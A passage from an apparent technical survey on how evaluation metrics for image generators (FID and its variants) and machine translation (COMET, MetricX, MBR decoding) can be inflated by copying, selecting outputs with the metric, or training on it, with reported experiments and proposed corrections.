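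A generator can copy some kinds of image and draw others badly, so Meehan and colleagues also divide the images into clusters, compute Z in each and take a weighted average. On simple two-dimensional data, their statistic fell sharply as they made a model copy its training data more closely, while the Fréchet distance stayed almost the same. They also tested BigGAN, a leading generator at the time, on three ImageNet classes. Its images were closer to the training set than held-out photographs were, except when the researchers set its output to be nearly as varied as possible.

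This result may reflect a lack of variety rather than copying. *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (2023) repeated the test on other generators, replacing the training images with test images that the generators could not have memorised, and the results hardly changed. The statistic seemed to respond mainly to a lack of variety, since a generator that produces only typical images will be close to the training set without copying from it. BigGAN's low scores came from settings that restrict variety.

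The test can also miss blatant copying. *Data-Copying in Generative Models* (Bhattacharjee, Dasgupta and Chaudhuri, 2023) constructs a model that outputs an exact training point 40% of the time and a poor imitation the other 60%. The copies are never farther from the training set than held-out points. But if the poor imitations are farther away in five out of six comparisons, the model's outputs are farther away in 0.6 × 5/6 = 0.5 of all comparisons, the same rate expected from a model that learned the distribution without copying. Clustering doesn't help when copies and imitations fall in the same clusters.

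Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore look for copying around each training point separately. They count an output as a copy if it falls in a small region around a training point where the model's outputs are at least λ times as common as real data. The user chooses λ and the maximum size of the region. The copy rate is the share of outputs that meet this condition, which is 40% in their example. A model that put a colour filter over every training image would still go undetected, because its outputs would be far from the originals in pixel terms.

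### Newer measures of copying

Jiralerspong and colleagues propose Feature Likelihood Divergence, a metric that combines quality, variety and novelty in one score. It places a bell curve around the features of each generated image and adjusts the curves' widths to fit the training images as closely as possible. A copy has nearly the same features as a training image, so its curve becomes extremely narrow and gives almost no probability to anything else. The score depends on how much probability all the curves together give to held-out images, so copies make it worse.

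A simpler check divides a generated image's distance to its nearest training image by its distance to the second nearest. Pai and colleagues count an image as memorised if this ratio is below one third. *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories* (2026) uses the same rule and treats FID as secondary, because reproducing the reference images can improve FID. The rule should miss copies of duplicated training images, since such a copy would be equally close to two training images.

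A fixed similarity threshold can flag leakage where none occurred. In *Not All Similarity Is Leakage*, Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues (2026) studied collections of synthetic faces, which may reveal real people from the training data. The usual method flags a generated face if a recognition program finds a close enough match among real ones. It flagged every face in the IDNet collection as leaked from a set of 4.2 million photographs that IDNet's generator had never used. Almost any face probably has a lookalike in a set that large.

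Borsukiewicz and colleagues adapted the test by Meehan and colleagues. They had no held-out faces to compare with, so they measured how closely each real person resembles the most similar other person in the real collection. A score of 50 means synthetic faces are no closer to real ones than different real people are to each other. By this measure, three of the nine synthetic collections leaked, including IDNet.

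### Why do real photographs lose to generated ones?

ImageNet includes 50,000 validation photographs outside the training set. Yang and colleagues scored them as if a generator had produced them and got an FID of 1.68. Several generators got lower, and therefore better, FIDs. The last column below averages the Fréchet distance over six feature spaces, including Inception's, after dividing each distance by the validation photographs' distance in the same space.

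| Images | FID | Average ratio over six feature spaces |
|---|---|---|
| Validation photographs | 1.68 | 1.00 |
| LightningDiT | 1.42 | 4.57 |
| REPA-E | 1.17 | 3.04 |
| RAE-XL | 1.16 | 3.26 |
| BAR-L | 1.01 | 3.57 |

The generated images are not more realistic than photographs. In a study, people preferred real photographs to the output of even the best generator tested.

Copying probably explains little of the generators' lead. A copy of a photograph has the same features as the original in every network, so a generator that got its lead by copying its training images would have ratios near zero in all six feature spaces. BAR-L's ratio is 0.60 for Inception but averages about 4.2 over the other five.

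Direct searches also found few copies. *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* examined 100,000 images from each of 41 generators. It found exact copies from most of the generators trained on CIFAR-10, but no conclusive evidence of pixel-level copying on ImageNet. Fewer than 0.5% of the images from DiT-XL-2, a large diffusion model, were close reconstructions of training photographs. The search predates the generators in the table and could have missed images assembled from parts of several photographs. Pai and colleagues found no copies from a model trained on 250,000 ImageNet photographs, a fifth of the full set, though larger models can memorise more.

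LightningDiT's FID is 15% lower than that of the validation photographs, and BAR-L's is 40% lower. Random variation is too small to explain these gaps. In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) trained the same generator 25 times with different random seeds. FID varied by about 1.3% between training runs and by about 0.4% between batches from the same model.

Estimating a covariance matrix from a limited number of images tends to raise FID, and this systematic error is harder to dismiss. *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (2026) found that in some settings the usual estimate was still noticeably too high with 300,000 images. The error affects both the generated images and the 50,000 validation photographs, so it should largely cancel out, but its size can differ between models. *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025) reports that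 generating exactly 50 images per class lowers FID compared with choosing classes at random, but this can't explain a lead over the validation photographs, which also number 50 per class.

Tuning gives generators an advantage that photographs lack. Many generators have a guidance setting, which controls how strongly an image must fit its class. Dufour and colleagues recommend choosing the setting that gives the lowest FID, which reduced the average FID in their experiment from 34.74 to 7.42. Much of that gain presumably reflects better images, but choosing the setting this way also uses the reference set to decide what the generator will output.

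The best explanation is therefore that generators now match the statistics FID measures more closely than a fresh sample of photographs does, but differ from photographs in other ways. Yang and colleagues lowered FID to 0.72 by training directly on it, but even that generator was nearly five times as far from the training set as the validation photographs were, averaged over the six feature spaces. *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* (2026) describes a related mismatch on another dataset, COCO, where more computation per image made the results visibly sharper but worsened FID.

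The 1.68 figure is also a useful warning level, because a generator that had learned the true distribution and nothing else about the training set should score about as well as new photographs do. A much lower score suggests that something other than realism is contributing. But the validation photographs may differ slightly from the training set as a whole, so a random sample of photographs set aside before training would give a cleaner baseline.

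### What would a held-out reference set fix?

Copying would no longer earn a perfect score if evaluators computed the reference statistics from photographs the generator had never seen. When Gulrajani and colleagues switched the reference set from training images to test images in their CIFAR-10 experiment, the FID of the replayed training set rose from 0.51 to 5.63, while the GAN's stayed at 38.6. A large gap between a generator's scores against training and test images can therefore reveal copying.

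But 5.63 is still far better than 38.6. The training photographs are a sample of real images, so they resemble any other such sample, and FID does not measure whether an image is new. Jiralerspong and colleagues found that their copycat model beat the best generators of 2023 even on held-out images. Feature Likelihood Divergence and the test by Meehan and colleagues both penalise copying by using the training set as well.

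As another solution, Gulrajani and colleagues trained a new network to tell generated images from real ones and used its success as the score. Given enough samples, such a network can learn to recognise a limited stock of repeated images. On held-out photographs, their GAN scored 12.97 and the replayed training set scored 14.62, where lower is again better. Two other types of generator scored worse than the replayed training set. The GAN may have done better because it had trained against a similar network.

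Held-out photographs would help even less with the validation paradox. With training sets as large as ImageNet's, the mean and covariance of new photographs are close to those of the training set, so a generator that matches one set's statistics will nearly match the other's. Held-out sets are also usually smaller, which makes estimates of the mean and covariance less reliable.

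## How can a score improve when only the metric's features have leaked?

Many recent generators get a better FID than new photographs do, yet researchers have found few copies in their output. FID compares only the images' Inception features, so a generator can score well without copying. If information about those features reaches the generator through its training or through the selection of its output, its FID can improve without its images looking any better.

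### What the Inception network responds to

Inception was trained to sort photographs into ImageNet's classes, and a single linear step turns its features into class scores. ImageNet has classes for seat belts, bow ties and oboes, but none for people or faces. In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) studied FFHQ, a collection of portrait photographs used to test face generators, and mapped the parts of each generated portrait that affect FID most. These parts were usually outside the face, in areas where Inception had detected an object such as a seat belt.

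To see how someone could exploit this, suppose that one feature is 1 when a portrait includes a bow tie and 0 otherwise. It averages 0.3 over the real portraits and 0.1 over the generated ones, and the difference adds to the FID. Picking each generated portrait with a bow tie about four times as often as each of the others raises the generated average to 0.3, so this feature no longer adds to the FID, even though the faces are no better than before.

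In their first experiment, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues recorded the most likely ImageNet class for each of 50,000 real portraits, then selected generated portraits so that each class had the same count in both sets. This lowered FID from 5.30 to 4.70.

Next they used an optimiser to choose the images. They generated 250,000 portraits with StyleGAN2, a leading GAN of the time, and gave each portrait a weight, which the optimiser adjusted to minimise FID. They then drew 50,000 portraits at random, using the weights as probabilities. The generator did not change. To find out whether the chosen set was really better, they also computed the Fréchet distance with features from three other networks.

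| Network supplying the features | Learned ImageNet's classes? | Random portraits | Chosen portraits | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 (the usual FID) | Yes | 5.30 | 1.78 | −66.4% |
| ResNet-50 | Yes | 6.11 | 3.85 | −37.0% |
| SwAV | No | 1.42 | 1.24 | −12.7% |
| CLIP | No | 2.76 | 2.64 | −4.3% |

Most of the drop in FID came from changes that people can't see, though the images may have improved slightly. A real improvement of 66% would be obvious in the images, but the portraits with the highest weights had visible flaws about as often as those with the lowest. The distance based on CLIP, a network that learned to match images with captions, also hardly changed.

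The ResNet-50 result suggests that a second network is a poor check if it has learned the same classes as Inception. ResNet-50 played no part in the selection, yet the distance measured with it fell by more than a third, presumably because of those shared classes. Changing the formula doesn't help either. Kernel Inception Distance, which compares the same Inception features in a different way, fell by 87.5% although nobody had optimised for it.

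Besides the Inception network, the optimiser needed the mean and covariance of the real portraits' features. The mean and covariance only summarise those features, so the optimiser had no photograph to copy.

### An accidental leak

The CLIP-based distance can change substantially when image quality does. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found that it differed by about 40% between StyleGAN2 and Projected FastGAN, two face generators with similar FIDs. StyleGAN2 had the better score. Its portraits were also visibly less distorted, and an earlier study had found that people preferred them.

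Projected FastGAN probably owes its good FID to the way it trains. Its discriminator, the network trained to tell generated images from real ones, receives the images as features from EfficientNet, which was trained to classify ImageNet. The generator therefore has to reproduce whatever EfficientNet detects in the real portraits, presumably including the seat belts and bow ties that affect FID. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues call this an "accidental leak" of information from the pre-trained network, and suspect that similar leaks occur when developers use an ImageNet classifier to filter training data or guide a generator's output.

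The two generators also differ in design, so the comparison doesn't prove that EfficientNet was responsible. Training the same generator with and without EfficientNet's features would be a cleaner test. But the portrait-choosing experiment shows that matching ImageNet classes alone can produce an effect this large.

### Making the metric a training target

Developers can also train a generator to lower its FID directly. The FID formula is differentiable, so they can calculate how to change each of the generator's weights to reduce the score. Mathiasen and Hvilshøj (2020), in *Backpropagating through Fréchet Inception Distance*, found a fast way to do this and added FID to the training objectives of three GANs. SNGAN's FID on CIFAR-10 fell from 21.8 to 11.5, lower than the published scores of two newer and more elaborate GANs.

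The model was trained to improve its FID against the training images, but the result was measured against validation images. Switching to validation images can't separate real gains from apparent ones here, because the two sets have nearly the same feature statistics.

Mathiasen and Hvilshøj estimated FID from only 128 generated images at a time, which is far too few to estimate the covariance of 2,048 features well. Yang and colleagues, whose FID of 0.72 is well below that of new photographs, solved this with a method called FD-loss. It fine-tunes an existing generator in a repeated cycle:

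1. The generator makes a batch of 1,024 images, and Inception extracts their features.
2. The batch updates a running estimate of the mean, μ_new = 0.999·μ_old + 0.001·μ_batch. A similar update gives the covariance.
3. The FID formula compares these estimates with the mean and covariance of the real images, which the researchers computed once in advance.
4. The generator's weights change slightly in the direction that lowers the distance, with the contribution of earlier batches held fixed.

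The running estimate draws on many thousands of images, but the computer only has to trace the effect of the latest 1,024. With statistics from single batches, the FID of a small generator called pMF-B worsened from 3.31 to 3.84. With the running estimate, it fell to 0.81 instead. The largest version, pMF-H, improved from 2.29 to 0.72, and it makes each image in a single step rather than refining it over dozens.

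During this extra training, the generators received only a mean, a covariance matrix and a signal from the Inception network about how to match them. They received no real images.

### Lower FID, worse images

In *AdvFD*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use the term "Fréchet hacking" for cases where the optimised distance keeps falling while the images, or distances in other feature spaces, get worse or fail to improve. In their simplest demonstration, they left pMF-B unchanged and learned a single pattern of noise to add to all its images. The noise was plainly visible, but it lowered FID from 3.31 to 2.56.

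The same problem appeared in ordinary training. When another generator, JiT-B, was fine-tuned on Inception features alone, its distance in Inception's feature space improved by 29.4% between 50,000 and 75,000 steps, while its distance in CLIP's feature space got 8.5% worse.

Longer training doesn't always have this effect. In another of their tests, JiT-B was trained on features from three networks at once, including Inception, and training it for longer raised its FID from 1.00 to 1.71. That is a different problem, because the training was failing at its own objective.

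Yang and colleagues deliberately produced a more extreme case by training pMF-B on Inception-based scores with steps 100 times larger than usual. FID fell to 2.09, but the images had obvious flaws and unnatural colours. The average distance over six feature spaces, including Inception's, rose from 13.70 to 50.66.

An image can have the right features without showing anything recognisable. A 64×64 colour image has 12,288 pixel values but only 2,048 Inception features, so a vast number of different images share almost the same features, and few of them need to look like photographs. In *On the Robustness of Quality Measures for GANs*, Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2022) started from random noise and adjusted the pixels of each image until its features nearly matched those of a real one. The resulting images still looked like noise, yet their FID to ImageNet was 1.05. They also worsened the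 FID of real photographs from 0 to about 7,900 with changes too small to see.

In *What FID Hides*, Chen (2026) optimised 512 noise images so that only their overall mean and covariance matched those of real photographs. The images remained unrecognisable but scored 24.7, better than the 58.6 scored by a held-out set of real photographs. Repeating the experiment with CIFAR-10 gave 31.1 for the noise images and 76.0 for the real ones.

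These baselines are so high because 512 images give a poor estimate of the covariance. Small sets of photographs differ by chance, and the optimised images, unlike the held-out photographs, could be made to match the chance features of one particular set. The noise would probably lose much of its lead against a different set of photographs. Even a tie would be a bad result for FID, though, because it would mean that noise scored as well as real photographs.

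Chen's proposed alternative, ZID, measures how similar individual images are to one another instead of comparing only means and covariances. It gave the noise a score of 17.2 and the held-out photographs 0.86, where lower is better. It still relies on Inception features, so it would presumably miss the noise images made by Alfarra and colleagues, which match real photographs one by one.

### Training on features can also improve images

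Most of these failures come from deliberate attacks or excessive training. In more ordinary use, optimising a feature distance often makes images better.

Mathiasen and Hvilshøj's experiments illustrate both outcomes. They removed BigGAN's second network so that it could not influence the result, and trained the generator only to lower FID. A dog without a head gained features such as ears and eyes, and a bird without a beak gained something like one. The researchers suggest that if some Inception feature responds to heads, too few heads in the generated images will raise FID, so training adds more. But FID depends on how often heads appear across all the images, not on which dog they belong to, and some dogs ended up with two heads.

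Unrealistic artefacts also appeared when a different type of generator was trained on FID, and when SNGAN's discriminator was removed early in training. SNGAN had shown no such artefacts with the discriminator in place, probably because the discriminator penalised faults that FID missed.

Yang and colleagues asked 17 people to compare images from three generators before and after FD-loss training. They preferred the images made after training for all three generators. This shows that a generator can learn something useful from feature statistics without seeing another photograph. It doesn't show that Inception features alone would have worked as well, because the training used features from three networks.

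FD-loss can also turn a multi-step generator into a single-step one. JiT-L normally refines an image over 50 steps, and when the researchers made it produce images in a single step, its FID was 292. After training with FD-loss on Inception features, it made sensible single-step images with an FID of 0.77. That was far better than the 50-step original's 2.59, but its average distance over the six feature spaces was worse, at 12.86 against 10.73.

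### Checking with features the generator has not trained on

A real improvement, unlike one specific to Inception, should show up in other feature spaces. Yang and colleagues trained versions of pMF-B on different networks' features, then measured each version with CLIP, which was not used in the training. The CLIP figures below are each version's distance divided by the distance for ImageNet's validation photographs, which therefore score 1.

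| Features used in training | FID | CLIP-based ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 3.31 | 23.30 |
| Inception | 0.81 | 21.07 |
| MAE | 6.42 | 13.19 |
| SigLIP | 7.71 | 10.84 |
| SigLIP, Inception and MAE | 0.94 | 9.81 |

Training on Inception cut FID by 76% but the CLIP-based ratio by only 10%. Training on SigLIP more than doubled FID but cut the CLIP-based ratio by more than half. SigLIP and CLIP both learned from images paired with text, so some of that gain may come from their similarity. The MAE result is more convincing because MAE learned by filling in hidden parts of images. Training on it nearly doubled FID but cut the CLIP-based ratio by 43%. The researchers also judged that the generators trained on newer networks drew objects better than the one with the lowest FID.

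Yang and colleagues therefore propose averaging these ratios over several feature spaces, a measure they call FDr. With six networks in the average, a generator can no longer get a good score by doing well on Inception alone. But the average is a weaker check once developers train on some of the six. The best all-round version of FD-loss trains on SigLIP, Inception and MAE, which are half of the networks used in the score.

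Gao and colleagues gave a separate figure for the three networks not used in training (ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and CLIP). The six-network figure is the average of the two halves, so the figure for the three networks used in training can be calculated from these two.

| Generator | All six networks | The three that FD-loss trains on | The other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| JiT-L, original | 10.73 | 11.19 | 10.27 |
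| JiT-L after FD-loss | 3.24 | 1.02 | 5.46 |
| JiT-L after AdvFD | 2.01 | 0.82 | 3.20 |
| BAR-L | 3.57 | 3.79 | 3.35 |
| RAE-XL | 3.26 | 2.60 | 3.92 |

Before the extra training with FD-loss, JiT-L scored about the same on the three networks used in that training as on the three that weren't. Afterwards, on the used networks, it was as close to the training images as new photographs are, but on the unused ones it was more than five times as far away as new photographs. It ranks ahead of BAR-L and RAE-XL on the overall average but behind both on the unused networks. Its score improved by 47% on the unused networks, compared with 70% on the overall average. The same problem occurs in language models, where training too hard on a learned reward makes the output worse.

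Gao and colleagues' method, AdvFD, tries to prevent this by adding a network that adjusts its features to make real and generated images look as different as possible. The generator then adjusts its images to reduce the difference, and the cycle repeats. A fault that the features don't capture at one point may therefore be captured later. The network could also increase the Fréchet distance simply by making all its features larger, since doubling them quadruples the distance. AdvFD prevents this by rescaling the features so that those of the real images keep roughly the same mean and covariance.

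AdvFD lowered JiT-L's score on the three unused networks from 5.46 to 3.20, so its gains are not limited to the features it trained on. But Gao and colleagues also reported scores on those networks when comparing versions of their method, and their main results use the setting that did best. If those scores influenced the choice, the three networks were not fully held out. A network used in neither training nor design would give a stricter test.

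A better score in more than one feature space doesn't guarantee better pictures either. In *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, Lee and Kim (2026) analysed the FID of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image generator, against COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. One direction in the 2,048-dimensional feature space accounted for 24% of the distance. It ran from cluttered scenes to simple pictures of one subject, and the generated images were simpler than the real ones. DINOv2's features showed the same main difference. A generator could probably lower both distances by adding clutter, which would make its output more like COCO without making any one picture more realistic. Yang and colleagues believe that some flaws escape every network they tested, so they also asked people.

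Kynkäänniemi and colleagues still consider FID reliable for spotting failed training, tracking a run's progress and comparing small changes to one system. They advise more caution when comparing systems with different designs or training methods. But the JiT-B result shows that FID can also mislead within a single run if that run optimises it. Mathiasen and Hvilshøj asked researchers to label any generator that trains on FID. That label would apply to generators trained with FD-loss, but not to ones like Projected FastGAN, whose training objective did not include FID.

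## Why do metrics overrate translations that they helped to choose?

Choosing portraits by FID improved the score far more than it improved the portraits. Developers of translation systems routinely do something similar. The system generates many translations of a sentence, scores them with a metric, and outputs the highest-scoring one. If the developers then evaluate the system with that metric or a related one, the result partly reflects how thoroughly they searched for high scores. Pombal and colleagues call this metric interference. Unlike a leak of reference translations, it can happen without access to the test.

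Their formula for the resulting score is M(x, h(x; M′), r), where M′ is the metric that shaped the output. It covers both direct and indirect interference. Interference is direct when the metric is used to choose among finished outputs. It is indirect when developers use the metric to filter training data or to reward the system during training. The metric then influences the system's weights, θ, and the score becomes M(x, h(x; θ(M)), r).

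### Choosing a translation by consensus

Many metrics need a reference translation, and a system has none while it is working. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding gets around this by using the system's own translations as stand-ins:

1. The system samples a set of candidate translations of the same sentence.
2. The metric scores each candidate as if each of the others were the reference.
3. The system averages each candidate's scores and outputs the candidate with the highest average.

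Given candidates hᵢ, n stand-in references yⱼ and a metric u, the system picks the hᵢ that maximises (1/n)·Σⱼ u(hᵢ, yⱼ).

Suppose a system has to translate the menu item "calamares a la plancha" (grilled squid). It samples three candidates, and an invented metric gives the following similarities.

| Candidate | Against "grilled squid" | Against "fried squid" | Against "fried squid rings" | Average |
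|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grilled squid | – | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.40 |
| Fried squid | 0.5 | – | 0.8 | 0.65 |
| Fried squid rings | 0.3 | 0.8 | – | 0.55 |

The system outputs "fried squid", which is wrong. MBR decoding relies on good translations resembling one another more than bad ones do, and here two candidates contain the same mistake. If the third candidate had been "squid from the grill", the system would probably have chosen the correct translation.

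Even when the candidates share no mistake, choosing by a metric favours translations that the metric overrates. Suppose that 20 candidates are equally good and that the metric's errors on them are random and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 point. The largest of the 20 errors is about 1.9 points on average, so choosing the highest-scoring candidate raises the score by about that much without improving the translation. In MBR decoding, the final score uses a real reference instead of the stand-ins, so it is inflated only by errors that the metric also makes with the real reference.

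### What happens when COMET does the choosing?

Pombal and colleagues tested this with Tower-v2-7B, a language model built for translation. The model translated the 2023 WMT test set between English and German and between English and Chinese, in both directions. For each passage, the researchers sampled 20 candidates and chose among them by MBR decoding with one of four metrics. COMET, like BLEURT, is a learned metric, while chrF works like BLEU but counts shared strings of characters instead of words. The baseline was greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token and uses no metric.

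The distortion was largest from English to Chinese. CometKiwi, in the third column of scores, is a reference-free relative of COMET.

| Method of choosing | COMET | BLEURT | CometKiwi | chrF | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 43.23 | 44.46 |
| MBR with COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 | 39.75 | 40.21 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 | 38.91 | 39.14 |
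| MBR with chrF | 87.15 | 72.78 | 81.16 | 43.45 | 43.97 |

Choosing by COMET raised COMET by 1.16 points and lowered chrF by 3.48. COMET and BLEURT each rated the other's choices slightly below the greedy translations, but in the other three language directions every pair of learned metrics agreed. Two LLM judges behaved in the same way from Chinese to English. Choosing by one of them, Prometheus 2, raised its own average grade from 3.54 to 4.06 and lowered COMET from 81.58 to 80.78. (This is a separate problem from preference leakage, where a judge favours models trained on its own or a related model's writing.)

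chrF may have fallen because the translations used different words from the reference, and it is a poor guide to human opinion, so the fall doesn't prove that the translations got worse. Pombal and colleagues therefore looked at individual translations, first testing an improvement that didn't involve choosing translations with a metric. When they replaced the 7-billion-parameter model with a 70-billion-parameter version, COMET and chrF moved in the same direction on more than 70% of the translations. When they switched the smaller model from greedy decoding to choosing translations with COMET, the two metrics moved in the same direction on about 63%, while on about 33% COMET rose and chrF fell.

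Disagreements therefore became only somewhat more common, but nearly all of them now favoured COMET. Where chrF had not changed, COMET still rose by almost 2 points on average. Pombal and colleagues warn against interpreting this rise as in ordinary comparisons between systems, where a lead of that size would mean that people prefer the winner about 95% of the time. They found a similar distortion when they compared COMET with human scores on the 2024 English-to-Chinese test, so it isn't specific to comparisons with chrF.

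A weaker system may have more to gain from the same method. In *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026) used a translation model with only 418 million parameters and 256 candidates per sentence. From English to German, choosing translations by COMET raised COMET by 8.0 points, CometKiwi by 4.9, BLEURT by 3.3 and chrF by 0.5, while BLEU fell by 0.5. Since even chrF rose, some of the improvement was probably real. But whichever of the five metrics they used for choosing, that metric gained more points than any other on the chosen translations.

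### Filtering training data does less damage

To study indirect interference, Pombal and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model, Gemma 2B, on 80,000 translation examples from a pool of 10 million. They picked the examples either at random or by taking those rated highest by one of three learned metrics, CometKiwi, XCOMET or MetricX. The three metrics' selections hardly overlapped. For English-to-Chinese translation, each metric gave its best score to the model trained on the examples that metric had selected.

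However, filtering improved scores on most metrics. On the reference-free version of MetricX, where lower is better, random examples led to a score of 3.93, examples selected with MetricX to 2.44, and examples selected with CometKiwi to 2.59. Selecting with CometKiwi therefore achieved 90% of the improvement that came from selecting with MetricX itself. It also improved chrF and BLEU. Interference mainly makes it hard to tell which filter is best, because the filters differ so little that each metric's bias can determine which one ranks first.

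### Does evaluation with a different metric help?

Researchers usually deal with interference by choosing translations with one metric and evaluating them with another. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) chose translations with only CometKiwi, then evaluated them with five other metrics and, for English to Japanese, with human raters. *When is more search useful?* (2026) instead used COMET for both steps in its main experiments, so it describes its results as showing how well extra search improves that metric.

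A second metric helps only to the extent that its errors are independent of the first one's. In the example with 20 equally good candidates, if the second metric's errors are as large as the first's and have a correlation of 0.5 with them, the second metric will show a false gain of about 0.9 points, half as much as the first. Learned metrics often have similar designs and are trained on similar human ratings, so their errors are probably somewhat correlated. Pombal and colleagues found that choosing by BLEURT distorted COMET scores in much the same way as choosing by COMET, but less strongly.

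Pombal and colleagues also checked whether switching metrics would have helped in the 2024 WMT competition. One entry, Tower-v2-MBR, had used COMET to choose its translations. It came first in all 11 language pairs on automatic metrics, but not in the human evaluation. The organisers had warned in *Preliminary WMT24 Ranking of General MT Systems and LLMs* (2024) that such entries would get artificially high scores. Pombal and colleagues compared this entry with its rivals and measured how closely each metric's confidence in the winner matched the confidence that human scores justified. On a scale where 1 is perfect, COMET scored 0.828, MetricX 0.822 and XCOMET 0.820, so replacing COMET with either of the others would have made the ranking slightly less accurate.

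Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) tested the remedy against human ratings on a larger scale in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*. Gemini 1.0 Pro, a Google language model, wrote 128 candidates per passage in 14 language pairs, and the researchers used many metrics to choose among them. In six of the pairs, raters marked the errors in translations of 400 passages. The same rater judged every translation of a given passage, so a strict rater could not put one method at a disadvantage.

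Raters generally did not score translations chosen by a single metric higher than those from greedy decoding, and in some languages they scored them significantly lower. Yet other learned metrics showed clear gains. For example, raters scored the translations chosen by the reference-free version of MetricX lower than the greedy ones, but six other learned metrics from the MetricX and COMET families scored them higher. BLEURT and the 2022 version of COMET agreed with the raters, so learned metrics don't all share the same bias.

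One Chinese sentence shows how this can happen. A seller says that an item has not shipped yet and can only go out in the afternoon. MBR decoding with either MetricX or XCOMET chose a version in which the seller doesn't have the item in stock. The rater counted this as a serious error, but MetricX gave it a better score (0.259) than the accurate greedy translation (0.659), since lower scores are better.

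Kovacs and colleagues suggest that the choice favoured fluency over accuracy. In Chinese-to-English user reviews, choosing by MetricX cut the average penalty for fluency errors from 0.51 to 0.22 but raised the penalty for accuracy errors from 1.23 to 2.36. MetricX compares a candidate with the stand-in references and does not use the source sentence, so a translation with a fluent mistake can be chosen if many candidates share the mistake, as happened with "fried squid". Earlier studies had found that people preferred translations chosen by MBR decoding. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that their result differs because older systems gained more from the extra fluency, whereas greedy translations from recent language models are already fluent. The gains for Soetedjo and colleagues' small model are consistent with this, although that comparison had no human ratings.

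### Combining metrics

If metrics make different mistakes, a translation that scores well on many of them is less likely to do so because of any one metric's mistakes. Kovacs and colleagues ranked the 128 candidates by each metric, averaged each candidate's ranks and chose the candidate with the best average. In the stock example, CometKiwi and COMET scored the mistranslation lower than the greedy version, so the mistranslation did not have the best average rank.

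The best combination included both learned and word-overlap metrics. Raters scored its translations significantly higher than those from greedy decoding overall, and it was the best method in five of the six language pairs. But only one rater judged each translation, and all the translations came from one model.

Combining metrics in this way improves the translations but doesn't fix the evaluation, because every metric in the combination has influenced the output and fewer independent metrics are left to score it. Kovacs and colleagues leave open how to evaluate such systems automatically.

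Soetedjo and colleagues instead try to clean up a single metric's scores before choosing a translation. They put the scores of all candidates against all stand-in references in a table, then use singular value decomposition, a standard way to break a table into simpler patterns, and keep only the strongest ones. They expect real agreement among candidates to produce strong patterns and the metric's quirks to be closer to noise. This raised scores on other metrics when they chose translations with a learned metric, but worked less well with word-overlap metrics. It could not remove a bias that affects many candidates in the same way, because such a bias would also be a strong pattern.

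Combining several metrics for evaluation doesn't guarantee an unbiased ranking either. The 2025 WMT organisers averaged the scores of two LLM judges, two learned metrics that use references and one that doesn't. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, warned that learned metrics' scores correlate strongly with one another and that some entrants had trained their systems using the organisers' judging method as a reward. One system, Shy-hunyuan-MT, came first in all but one language pair on the automatic ranking, but Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, report that human raters placed it considerably below the best systems. Its developers had used preference tuning, which trains a model towards outputs that score better. If a metric supplied those scores,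 that would explain the gap, but the rankings alone can't establish that this was the cause.

### Correcting the score afterwards

Pombal and colleagues' own correction, MINTADJUST, estimates what the interfering metric's score would have been without interference. They trained a statistical model on translations that Tower-v2 had produced by greedy decoding, to predict each translation's COMET score from its scores on four other metrics. For translations chosen using COMET, they then replaced the real COMET score with the model's prediction. For example, if a chosen translation has a COMET score of 90, but greedily decoded translations with the same scores on the other four metrics average 86 on COMET, its adjusted score is 86.

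| Metric | Accuracy, all rivals | Accuracy, strongest rivals |
|---|---|---|
| COMET | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
| MetricX | 0.8219 | 0.6522 |
| Average of other metrics, as in the 2024 competition | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
| MINTADJUST | 0.8278 | 0.6846 |

These figures use the same accuracy measure as before and again compare Tower-v2-MBR with its rivals. MINTADJUST's advantage over unadjusted COMET is negligible across all rivals, and larger but still small against the strongest ones (GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro).

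Another version was much more accurate, scoring 0.866 across all rivals. It learned from the translations of all the other systems and used only metrics that need references. But it was the best of 18 versions that the researchers tried on the same data, so some of its lead may be luck. The method also requires evaluators to know which metric interfered, and developers may not disclose this. The other metrics may also share COMET's bias, which would make the prediction too high as well.

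### When the metric needs no reference

MBR decoding only approximates a reference-based score because the real reference stays hidden, but a system can compute a reference-free metric exactly. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, point out that such a metric is a function M(x, y) of the source x and the output y, and that a translation system also works by scoring possible outputs for a source. Anyone with the metric can therefore turn it into a system that outputs whichever y maximises M(x, y), so evaluating with the metric amounts to using one generator to grade another. By definition, no system can score higher on that metric than the one built from it.

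The metric Prism-src is an explicit case of this, because its score is the average log-probability that a translation model assigns to the output. Deutsch and colleagues had that model translate a German sentence saying that a man isn't ill but has a bad hangover. The German word for hangover, "Kater", also means tomcat, and the model wrote that he "has only one powerful cat". Prism-src rated this better (−0.4) than the human translation (−1.6).

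Deutsch and colleagues took a strong system's candidate translations and kept the one that COMET-QE scored highest for each sentence. The selected German-to-English translations scored 0.478, compared with 0.347 for the best entry in the 2019 WMT competition. Reference-based metrics often rated translations optimised in this way as average or worse. The researchers relied on those metrics because new human ratings would have cost too much, so the evidence of poor quality is indirect.

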